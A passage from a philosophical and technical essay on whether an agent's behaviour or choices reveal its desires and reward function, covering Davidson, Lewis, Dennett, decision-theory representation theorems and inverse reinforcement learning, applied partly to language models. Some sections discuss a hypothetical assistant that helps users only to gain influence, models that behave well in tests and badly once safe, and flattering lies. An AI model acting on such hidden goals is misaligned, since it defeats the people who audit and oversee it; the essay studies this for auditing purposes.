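Language models are not machines of Block's kind, as the arithmetic already suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes experiments that also support this. A network learning modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and it then lost the memorised answers. Another network was trained on lists of moves from Othello games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well from the fourth. So Block's table is not a good enough reason to deny that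 language models have desires.

### The best interpretation

Interpretationists also tie values to behaviour, but they don't try to translate statements about desires into statements about behaviour. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes them to it. The interpreter attributes a whole set of beliefs and desires together, so the view is consistent with the fact that a desire for ice cream produces no particular behaviour by itself. This is probably the most defensible view that ties values closely to behaviour.

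In Donald Davidson's version, a *radical interpreter* starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language, beliefs or desires and has to work them out from what the speaker says in which circumstances. Byrne's *Interpretivism* quotes Davidson as holding that meaning "is entirely determined by observable behaviour, even readily observable behaviour." The interpreter follows a principle of *charity*, making the speaker as intelligible as possible, usually by attributing mostly true beliefs. The interpreter still has some choices. If a speaker calls emeralds blue, the interpreter may decide that the speaker means green by "blue", or that the speaker means blue and is wrong about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thought this choice as harmless as the one between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

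Byrne objects with the case of a walker who notices a motionless rabbit in long grass, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of it and soon forgets. The walker believed the rabbit was there, and would have told a rabbit hunter if they had met one, but behaved exactly as if they had missed it. So an interpreter who knows only what people actually do will miss some of their beliefs, and an interpreter who also knows everything they would have done is quite unlike any real observer. Byrne concludes that Davidson and others were wrong about what an observer could find out, but adds that none of this counts against supervenience on dispositions. The objection has less force for language models, because a tester can restart the model from the same point and change the input to see what it would have done, though nobody can try every input.

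David Lewis asked what all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those inside his head, determine about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. These facts are a much wider supervenience base than Davidson's. Lewis was not asking how anyone could find out what they determine, which is why Byrne does not count him as an interpretationist in Davidson's sense. He answered by proposing constraints on a correct interpretation. It should have Karl believing and desiring roughly what he ought to, given his circumstances. The beliefs and desires it assigns him should give him reasons for what he does, and they should be able to show in his behaviour. (Three further constraints mostly concern his language.) Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy to remain. But if two radically different interpretations met all the constraints perfectly, he would have concluded that philosophers had not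 yet found all the constraints.

The principle of charity is awkward to apply when auditing an AI system. It is reasonable to interpret Karl as wanting roughly what he ought to want, because he is human and most humans want food, company and a quiet life. But an auditor who interprets a model this way assumes that its values are decent, which is what the audit is supposed to test.

Daniel Dennett argues that one can predict a system from its physical make-up, from its design, or from the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. The design is enough to predict an alarm clock, but the intentional stance is by far the most practical way to predict a chess computer. On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires. If two interpretations predict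 equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. Dennett writes that there can always be "a tie for first between two competing assignments of meaning". In such a tie the system's goals are indeterminate, not merely underdetermined by the evidence, so examining its internals would not settle what they are.

### Do language models want anything?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald say that a good interpretation should predict accurately, cover a wide range of circumstances, and make its predictions easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" fails because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" does well, since it also predicts that she won't want a sixth cup.

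Language models do fairly well by this standard. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle derive those answers from billions of weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. They think some hallucination doesn't defeat this case, though a model contradicting itself about everything would. They also note that having desires doesn't by itself make a system a threat, since on many views fish have desires too.

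Their other argument is about the names models sometimes invent for new things, such as a part of a diagram they have just drawn. On a standard theory, a speaker can introduce a name only by intending it to refer to something. If the invented names refer, either models have intentions or the standard theory needs changing. This is only weak evidence for intentions, because someone who doubts that models intend anything can also doubt that their new names refer.

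Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Block's machine makes no such mistakes. The lookup explanation of its replies is accurate but involves $10^{1500}$ entries, whereas "it wants its nephew to visit" is accurate and short. By the same three criteria, an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour therefore seems committed to the odd conclusion that the machine has desires. Some will accept that, while others will let the interpreter look inside for disqualifying facts, as Byrne says an interpretationist may, but then behaviour alone no longer settles whether the machine has desires.

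Goldstein and Levinstein think language models clearly have internal states that represent the world, but leave open whether the models are disposed to act in the way that desires require. One doubt is that a model only produces text, but they reply that a person who only ever typed could still want things, and that some models now control robot arms. They find coding agents more impressive. These agents break a task into parts, write and test the code, and change their plans when something fails, behaviour that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

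Against this, they note that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, that many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a single set of goals. The first point seems weak, since employees also get most of their work goals from someone else and still want to finish the job. Giving agents memory between sessions would remove the second. The third is more serious and is close to the problem of instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the gravest. A small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to say what goals the model had all along.

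They suggest two ways to explain the inconsistency. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps there is one agent with one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and some of its inconsistent statements are lies. These two interpretations may fit most transcripts equally well. They predict different behaviour when the user would be happier with a bad move or a false compliment, so a wider set of transcripts could favour one of them. If they predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation, Dennett would say that neither was more correct than the other.

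*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that to want something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role in producing action. On this view, two systems with the same policy can want different things, and the way to find out is to examine their internals. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier to settle for language models than for people, because researchers can examine every part of a network. David Chalmers has proposed interpreting models' internals in terms of attitudes such as desire.

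A researcher might prefer to avoid the dispute. Nobody has a test for whether a model "truly cares" or only imitates care, so it might be clearer to talk only about reward functions, learned estimates of value and the behaviour they lead to. The researcher would then ask how a caring model would act differently from an imitator, and check. This approach is sensible for most purposes, but even its supporters make an exception for deception, where a model acts well while some part of it evaluates outcomes by a hidden standard.

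A model that behaves well in tests but would behave badly once it was safe to do so has a different policy from an honest model. The exception therefore shows only that values don't supervene on the behavioural record, as the mice in the corridor already showed. They may still supervene on the policy. In practice, however, an auditor has only the record, and so may still need to examine the model's internals.

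### Two assistants with one policy

Suppose two assistants give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every possible input in every deployment. In the first, a representation of the user's welfare drives the choice of reply. In the second, a representation of the assistant's own future influence drives the choice, together with a fixed belief that helping the user is the best way to gain that influence. The views differ as follows.

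| View | Base for values | The two assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Supervenient behaviourism | Dispositions to behave | Have the same values |
| Davidson's interpretationism | Observable behaviour | Have the same values |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Patterns of behaviour that the stance predicts | Have the same values, which are indeterminate if two interpretations tie |
| Lewis's constraints | All the physical facts | May differ, if the constraints favour a different interpretation of each |
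| Representationalism | Internal representations and their causal roles | Differ, if the two representations really play the role of desires |

Owens (2014) defends a further view, that desires consist of dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. On this view, the assistants would differ if one were disposed to dwell on its own influence and the other were not, even if neither ever mentioned it. Block's argument does not settle the case, because neither assistant is looking up its answers.

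The behaviourist can reasonably reply to the representationalist that the second assistant must still believe helping is the best policy even when somebody leaves it alone with an unlocked server and a clear chance to take control. If its internal "desire for influence" never leads it to take such a chance, that state hardly functions as a desire, and perhaps the label is wrong.

The representationalist can answer that the desire has no effect on behaviour only because the belief never changes. By stipulation no input changes it, but retraining might. If a developer trained both assistants on the same new data, the second might lose its belief and keep its desire, and the two would then behave very differently. The policy does not capture this difference because it includes only what each assistant would do with its current weights. A behaviourist could widen the base to include what each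 would do after every possible change to its weights. But such changes, like the surgeon's probe, act directly on the inner workings, so the wider base would no longer be purely behavioural.

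## Would knowing every choice reveal an agent's beliefs and desires?

Knowing every choice an agent would make probably would not reveal its beliefs and desires, even if the agent were perfectly rational. A choice depends on both. A person may carry an umbrella because he thinks rain is likely or because he hates getting wet. Decision theorists have proved that enough choices can separate beliefs from desires under certain conditions, but real agents rarely meet those conditions.

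In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about Karl, including how he would have moved in other circumstances, and has to work out the rest, including his beliefs and desires. Lewis used decision theory to make one of his constraints on the interpreter exact. The beliefs and desires assigned to Karl should give what he does at a given time the highest expected utility of all the things he could do then.

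### How choices might separate beliefs from desires

An interpreter can separate beliefs from desires by holding the prize fixed. Suppose someone offers Karl a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if a coin lands heads. If he picks the coin, he presumably thinks rain is less likely than heads, however much or little he wants the money. Replacing the coin with a wheel that has a 40, 30 or 20 per cent chance of winning narrows down his probability for rain. Once the interpreter knows Karl's probabilities, his choices between bets with different prizes show how much more he wants one prize than another.

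Frank Ramsey (in 1931) and Leonard Savage (in 1954) turned this idea into *representation theorems*. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives their general form. Let $T$ be the function that takes a probability function $P$ and a utility function $U$ to the preferences they produce in a rational agent. If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then

$$T(P_1, U_1) = T(P_2, U_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (P_1, U_1) = (P_2, U_2)$$

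apart from a harmless rescaling of $U$. One axiom, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms make beliefs and desires identifiable, because only one pair could have produced them. There are many such theorems, and a review from 1981 covers 28.

To infer preferences from choices, the interpreter needs a further assumption, *revealed preference*. Under this assumption, Karl prefers A to B if he would choose A when A and B were his only options. Together with a suitable theorem, a complete list of Karl's choices would then seem to settle what he believes and wants.

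### A donation Karl never hears about again

Lewis nevertheless argued in 1983 that Karl's choices and evidence leave his beliefs and desires badly underdetermined. Elliott sets out the argument with three possible worlds, which here are three outcomes of a donation. Suppose Karl can give £10 to a charity that digs wells abroad, but could never find out what happened to the money. The charity may waste it, repair an old well or dig a new one. The table uses Elliott's numbers to give three interpretations of Karl, each with a probability and a value for every outcome.

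| If Karl gives, the charity | Generous Karl | Smug Karl | Perverse Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes the money | 0.1, value 3 | 0.3, value 7 | 0.3, value 9 |
| Repairs an old well | 0.2, value 6 | 0.3, value 7 | 0.2, value 6 |
| Digs a new well | 0.3, value 9 | 0, value 5 | 0.1, value 3 |

Generous Karl wants people to have water. Smug Karl likes having given and barely cares what the money does. Perverse Karl hopes that the charity wastes it. In each case the probability that he gives is 0.6 in total, and the expected value of giving is the average over the three outcomes. For generous Karl and smug Karl, respectively, it is

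$$\frac{0.1 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 9}{0.6} = 7 \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0 \times 5}{0.6} = 7$$

It is also 7 for perverse Karl. If keeping the money is worth 5, all three give.

They also agree in every later choice. Since no evidence can distinguish the three outcomes, any new evidence consistent with the donation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the average at 7. Asking Karl about his motives doesn't help, because his answer is also behaviour, and all three interpretations explain it equally well.

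The argument works only if Karl has beliefs or desires about details that his evidence and actions leave open, so that two worlds can differ in something he cares about even though he observes and does the same things in both. People meet this condition because they care about distant strangers and what happens after they die. A language model would meet it if it cared whether a user took its advice after the conversation ended.

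The two assistants in the previous section had the same policy, but retraining that changed a belief and left a desire in place might have made them behave differently. Elliott considers a similar test for Karl. If Karl's beliefs and desires are separate inner states, we can ask what would happen if they were combined differently. Giving would be worth 4.5 to someone with smug Karl's beliefs and generous Karl's desires, and 6 to someone with generous Karl's beliefs and smug Karl's desires. These differences might show up in choices. But the test can't distinguish generous Karl from perverse Karl, whose numbers are the same except that waste and a new well are swapped. Elliott therefore thinks the gap remains but may be less radical than Lewis's argument suggests.

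### Why the theorems do not close the gap

Lewis's argument doesn't contradict the representation theorems, because they require a different kind of information from the kind Lewis's interpreter has. Elliott points out that this gap would remain even for an agent who satisfied the theorems' axioms, so unrealistic axioms don't explain it.

To apply a theorem, the interpreter must know what Karl would choose from many different menus, but Lewis's interpreter knows how Karl would behave after receiving different evidence. If Karl ranks tea, coffee, milk and water in that order and all four are available, he drinks tea, which doesn't show whether he prefers coffee to milk. To find out, someone has to take the tea away and Karl has to learn that it has gone, perhaps by seeing an empty tin, which may change his other beliefs.

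One reply is to stipulate that an agent's options are different and ask what the agent would do then. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, answers with a case in which Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other rider go round him than stop. Suppose he can't change lanes. If he doesn't know this, he will still try to. If he finds out, he may conclude that the other rider can't change lanes either, and so stop.

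Suppose, for example, that carrying on is worth 10 to Karl if the other rider moves and −50 if they collide, while stopping is worth 0. If Karl thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other rider will move, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so he prefers it to stopping. If losing the option of changing lanes lowers that chance to 50 per cent, carrying on is worth −20, so he stops. His choice from the shorter menu then reveals the opposite of the preference he had when he could change lanes.

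Elliott accepts that small changes to a menu may leave a person's beliefs nearly intact, so an ordinary choice between coffee and milk is still good evidence of which drink the person prefers. But the theorems need a ranking of a great many options, including some that Karl would be astonished to have as his only options. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because telling a model that it has exactly two options also gives it evidence about its situation, and it may respond to that evidence.

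### Three ways for a theorem to fail

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about an agent, Karla, could use any existing theorem to work out her beliefs. They argue that each theorem has at least one of three faults: it leaves her beliefs underdetermined, sets conditions that real agents don't meet, or relies on information the interpreter could not have.

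Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Donald Davidson used, makes fairly modest demands but leaves beliefs underdetermined. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is about whether Karla thinks it more likely that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have one. Suppose her probabilities are 0.2 for London and 0.25 for Copenhagen, with utilities of 2 and 1, on a scale where news she already knew is worth 0. Another pair of functions fits her preferences just as well:

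$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + 0.5\,U(X)\big) \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + 0.5\,U(X)}$$

This works as long as every utility is above −2. The probabilities become 0.4 for London and 0.375 for Copenhagen, and the utilities become 1 and about 0.67. The products are still 0.4 and 0.25, and the order of the utilities is unchanged, but Karla now seems to think the London outcome is more likely.

Savage obtained a unique probability function by assuming much more. His theorem requires that, for every possible consequence, some act brings it about whatever the state of the world. Later work reduced this to two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. If Karla believes a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, the theorem still requires her to have a preference about an act with exactly the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or people survive for another 200,000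 years. It is hard to see what that act could be. Elliott is less concerned, because someone who cared about only two or three broad kinds of outcome might satisfy the assumption, though most people care about far more.

James Joyce and Richard Bradley kept Jeffrey's framework and added information to it. Joyce added facts about which propositions Karla thinks more likely than others, but those are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Bradley added preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Although a host can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, nobody can offer her a choice between the conditionals themselves, so no choice would reveal which conditional she prefers.

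Elliott objects that Lewis never needed these theorems. Their axioms are sufficient for preferences to have a unique representation, but an agent can have beliefs and desires without satisfying them. Lewis also relied on Karl's evidence and on what it would be reasonable for Karl to want. That seems a good defence of Lewis, but the trilemma remains a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer goals from choices alone.

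### The insurance problem

Choices can fail to reveal an agent's beliefs even about events that the agent will later observe. Suppose an insurer offers Karla a choice between £100 if she falls ill next year and £100 if she stays healthy, and she doesn't mind which she gets. If £100 is worth the same to her in sickness and in health, she must think the two equally likely. But she might need money more when she is ill. If £100 would then be worth four times as much to her, she must put the chance of illness at 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

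Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, because the value of the money depends on the state Karla is in when she gets it. The trick works for any set of bets. Let $x_s$ be what a bet pays in state $s$. For any other probability function $P'$ that gives every state some chance,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s, x_s) = \sum_s P'(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{P'(s)}\,U(s, x_s)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is a new utility function that exactly cancels the change in probabilities. Savage's theorem picks out a single $P$ only because it is limited to interpretations in which a consequence has the same value in every state. Someone whose choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms might still value money differently in sickness and in health. The earlier bet on rain has the same weakness, since £10 may be worth more to Karl on a wet day, when he would like to take a taxi.

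Decision theorists have usually thought that the problem can be solved only if the agent can influence which state occurs, as Karla could if she gave up smoking. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that it can be solved even without such influence. An interviewer could also ask Karla whether she would rather be ill with the £100 or healthy without it. Her answer would be informative, but she would not be choosing between things that an insurer can offer.

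### Lewis's remedy

To rule out strange interpretations, Lewis relied on a principle of charity, which says that Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given the life he has led. The same way of learning from evidence should lead to our beliefs given our experience and to something like Karl's beliefs given his, and the same basic values should underlie his desires and ours. The match is only approximate because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to jump to conclusions or to like raw eel.

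In later work Lewis gave priority to principles of *fit*, which connect inner states to their usual causes and effects. He then used principles of *humanity* to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. These principles rule out, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud. They also count against gerrymandered desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

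These principles count against smug Karl, who is certain without evidence that the charity will not dig a new well, and perverse Karl, who wants it to waste his money for no reason. Generous Karl is easier to understand, but the principles do not single him out. Someone who gave each outcome a probability of 0.2 and valued them at 4, 7 and 10 would also put the expected value of giving at 7, and would be just as reasonable.

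Charity looks like a clear case of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which goals are likely, or what counts as rational, that cannot be derived from observation alone. The principle of charity contains the word "ought". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret Karla in three different ways. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on the interpreter's own opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

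Lewis had a stronger defence. He thought the principles belong to the common-sense theory of people that gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning. Someone who ignored them would no longer be talking about beliefs and desires, much as someone who called a three-sided figure a square would not be talking about squares. According to the theory, people are only roughly rational, so an interpreter shouldn't explain away every mistake.

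If Lewis is right, charity is more than the interpreter's arbitrary preference. But it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because watching Karl could never establish it.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, later made Karl's attitudes depend partly on other people. He gives the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of the same model. A defective calculator in that state also has the number stored, even though the state doesn't do its usual job in that calculator. Likewise, if Karl is in a brain state that works as a desire for fame in most people, he desires fame, even if nothing he does suggests it.

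Two agents could therefore behave alike and want different things because they belong to different kinds. It is unclear what a language model's kind would be. It might include only copies with the same weights, or every model trained in a similar way. Lewis allowed that if people's brains differed enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and alternative versions of him.

### Is there a fact about what Karl wants?

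If two interpretations satisfy every constraint, a realist about the mind says that at most one of them is true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume realism, and on their view Karla may think snow is more likely in Copenhagen even if her preferences don't settle whether she thinks so. Someone else could then share all her preferences and have the opposite opinion, so beliefs would not supervene on preferences. The same could happen with desires.

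The alternative is that there is no fact of the matter. Lewis presupposed that where the physical facts stop determining Karl's attitudes, "there indeterminacy begins". If several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the interpretations conflict. We can then credit him only with the attitudes they all assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. But Lewis accepted only limited indeterminacy, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

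The no-fact view keeps supervenience on choices, but it implies that generous Karl and smug Karl are two descriptions of one person, whose concern for the villagers is indeterminate. That is hard to accept, because wanting strangers to have water seems different from wanting to feel good about oneself. It is easier to believe when the rival interpretations differ only slightly, for example about how much Karl values a repaired well. On either view, an observer who has only Karl's choices can't choose between the interpretations, but the realist has a reason to look for other evidence, for example in Karl's brain.

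### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

An observer might not care which interpretation is true as long as they could predict what the agent would do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind study how far behaviour allows such predictions. They generously assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. Finally, they assume that the observer can see the utility the AI is maximising, so its goal is known.

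Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the original population, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that gives them all that blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

The data show what happens to the 40 per cent who already had that blood pressure, but not how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug changed theirs. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 would help anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the new patients, and that treatment 0 would help anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data perfectly.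 The success rates for treatments 1 and 0 are 0.8 and 0.2 in one model, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't rule out either treatment.

In general, suppose an intervention sets a variable $Z$ to $z$. Let $g_1$ be the probability, in the original environment, that $Z$ is already $z$ and decision $d_1$ has a good outcome. Let $b_0$ be the probability there that $Z$ is already $z$ and $d_0$ has a bad outcome. For a choice like this one, the smallest advantage that the AI could see in $d_1$ over $d_0$ after the intervention is

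$$\min \Delta = g_1 + b_0 - 1$$

If this bound is above zero, the AI will certainly not choose $d_0$. The bound is more likely to be above zero when the new situation was already common. If 90 per cent of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the bound would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and an observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Observing a grounded AI in several environments also narrows the range.

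Other results are less encouraging. If the AI learns that something about the environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision it might then make. Behaviour also cannot show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have done equally well. Every possible record of its behaviour is compatible with it believing that they are perfectly fair or that they are very unfair.

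These worst-case bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer who knows something about the causes can derive tighter bounds. In the medical example, the range narrows if the observer can assume that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once some third variable is taken into account.

The most important assumption for inferring values is that the observer can see the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured outcome. If the AI counts at least 90 per cent of the good measured outcomes as good, the lower bounds on each treatment's advantage over the other fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured outcome, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour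 doesn't show which treatment it will prefer.

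## How much of a reward function does rational behaviour reveal?

A rational agent's behaviour in one environment usually leaves much of its reward function undetermined, but its behaviour in several well-chosen environments can reveal nearly all of it. Both results rest on strong assumptions. The observer must know how the agent's world works, that the agent knows this too, and that the agent either plans perfectly or makes mistakes in one particular pattern. The theorems in this section take the agent's beliefs as known and ask what behaviour shows about its goal, whereas Bellot and colleagues took the goal as known and asked about beliefs.

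### All the rewards that fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called the basic difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because every action earns the same reward.

Their theorem describes the whole set, and Amin and Singh restate it in matrix form. Let $P_\pi$ hold the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ those under always taking action $a$. The policy is optimal for a reward function $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

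$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The part after the first bracket is the value of following the policy from each state. The inequality therefore means doing $a$ once and then returning to the policy never helps.

Take the mouse that walks right along the corridor and stays at the cheese, with $\beta = 0.9$. If the door, water and cheese are worth $d$, $w$ and $c$, the theorem comes down to two conditions:

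$$c \ge w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9c + 0.1w \ge d$$

The cheese mouse (0, 0, 1), the thirsty mouse (0, 0.5, 1) and an indifferent mouse (0, 0, 0) all satisfy them. So does a frightened mouse (−2, −1, 0), which likes nothing in the corridor and only wants to get away from the door.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin, with a preference for rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a definite answer, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't support it over the other candidates, including those in which the mouse likes two things.

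Amin and Singh separate the ambiguities that a new experiment could remove from those that no experiment could. The second kind includes rescaling. Adding 2 to each of the frightened mouse's rewards and then halving them gives the thirsty mouse's rewards. The two mice would behave identically in every maze built from these three squares, and Amin and Singh regard the difference as a choice of units. That is fair for predicting a mouse's route, but less convincing for judging whether the mouse is having a bad time. An exit worth exactly 0 to both mice would distinguish them, since the frightened mouse would leave at once from the door and the thirsty mouse would walk to the cheese. But the experimenter would already have to know what the exit was worth to each mouse.

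Experiments also can't rule out that the mouse is indifferent, however many we run, because an indifferent mouse might happen to do whatever a mouse with preferences would do. Skalse and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that an agent takes each of its optimal actions at least some of the time. Under this assumption, a mouse that never steps left can't be indifferent, because every action is optimal for an indifferent mouse.

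### What mistakes reveal

A perfect planner shows which action is best but not by how much. A noisily rational agent shows both. It chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of doing $a$ now and planning well afterwards, and $\lambda$ measures how noisy the agent is. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes a perfect planner. Taking logarithms shows what an observer can learn:

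$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The two mice behaved identically in the corridor as perfect planners, but now they behave differently. At the water, walking on is worth 0.9 more to the cheese mouse than waiting one step, but only 0.45 more to the thirsty mouse. With $\lambda = 1$, the cheese mouse waits at the water 26 per cent of the time and the thirsty mouse 33 per cent.

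Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent never errs, but each option gets a small random boost or penalty that only the agent can feel. Kang proves that if these shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the model matches one in which the agent has no shocks and gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Both models give every choice the same probability, so no amount of behavioural data could tell them apart. Two mice could therefore behave the same way while wanting slightly different things, if one has whims and always follows them and the other has steady tastes and likes variety.

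### Two dogs with one policy

Even when behaviour is noisy, it leaves much of the reward function undetermined. Suppose a dog can be in the kitchen or the garden, and at each step it either stays put or goes through the door. The table gives two possible sets of rewards.

| Move | Garden dog | Doorway dog |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to garden | 1 | 10 |
| Stays in the garden | 1 | 0 |
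| Garden to kitchen | 0 | −10 |

The garden dog likes being in the garden. The doorway dog loves going out, hates coming in, and gets nothing from the garden. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$, both should go out and stay out. If the garden dog comes in for one step and goes straight back, it gets 9 instead of 10, while the doorway dog gets −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 instead of 0. Each loses exactly 1, so even if both are noisily rational, they make this mistake equally often.

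The doorway dog's rewards come from the garden dog's by *potential shaping*. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \beta\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 10 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\big(\beta\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's contribution remains, and the agent can't change where it started. Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

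Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, apart from rescaling, this is the only kind of added reward that is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. They were studying the extra rewards that engineers give a learning machine to speed up its training. Suppose a trainer gives the garden dog a bonus of 9 for going out but forgets the matching penalty for coming in. Staying out is still worth 10, but repeatedly coming in and going out is worth 9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 47, so the dog does that instead of staying out.

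Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how far this goes for an agent that gets the bonus for unpredictability. Pick any function $v$ at all to serve as the long-run value of each state. Exactly one reward function then gives the agent those values and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

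The reason is a matter of counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ numbers, and $n$ remain free. The corridor has nine unknowns, six observations and three free numbers. (An observer who knows that rewards depend only on the square has just three unknowns, which is why the noisy mice were so easy to tell apart.)

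Setting $v = 0$ gives an agent whose reward for each action is $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$. It finds every state equally valuable in the long run and likes each of its habits for its own sake. So we can't tell from a policy in one environment whether an agent wants some distant end or only the steps that lead there, which seems a serious gap in what we can learn about its values.

Some algorithms return a single reward function even when many fit the behaviour. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to choose one, and prove how quickly estimates approach it as data accumulate. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. More data will bring the estimate closer to the chosen reward function, which need not be the agent's.

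### When the odds change

Skalse and colleagues identify another gap, which appears when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose pulling a lever leads to X or Y with equal chance. One agent values both at 1. Another values X at 4 and Y at −2. For both, pulling the lever is worth 1 on average, so they treat it alike. The second agent's rewards are a *redistribution over successor states* of the first agent's. In general, $R_2$ is a redistribution of $R_1$ if, for every state and action,

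$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

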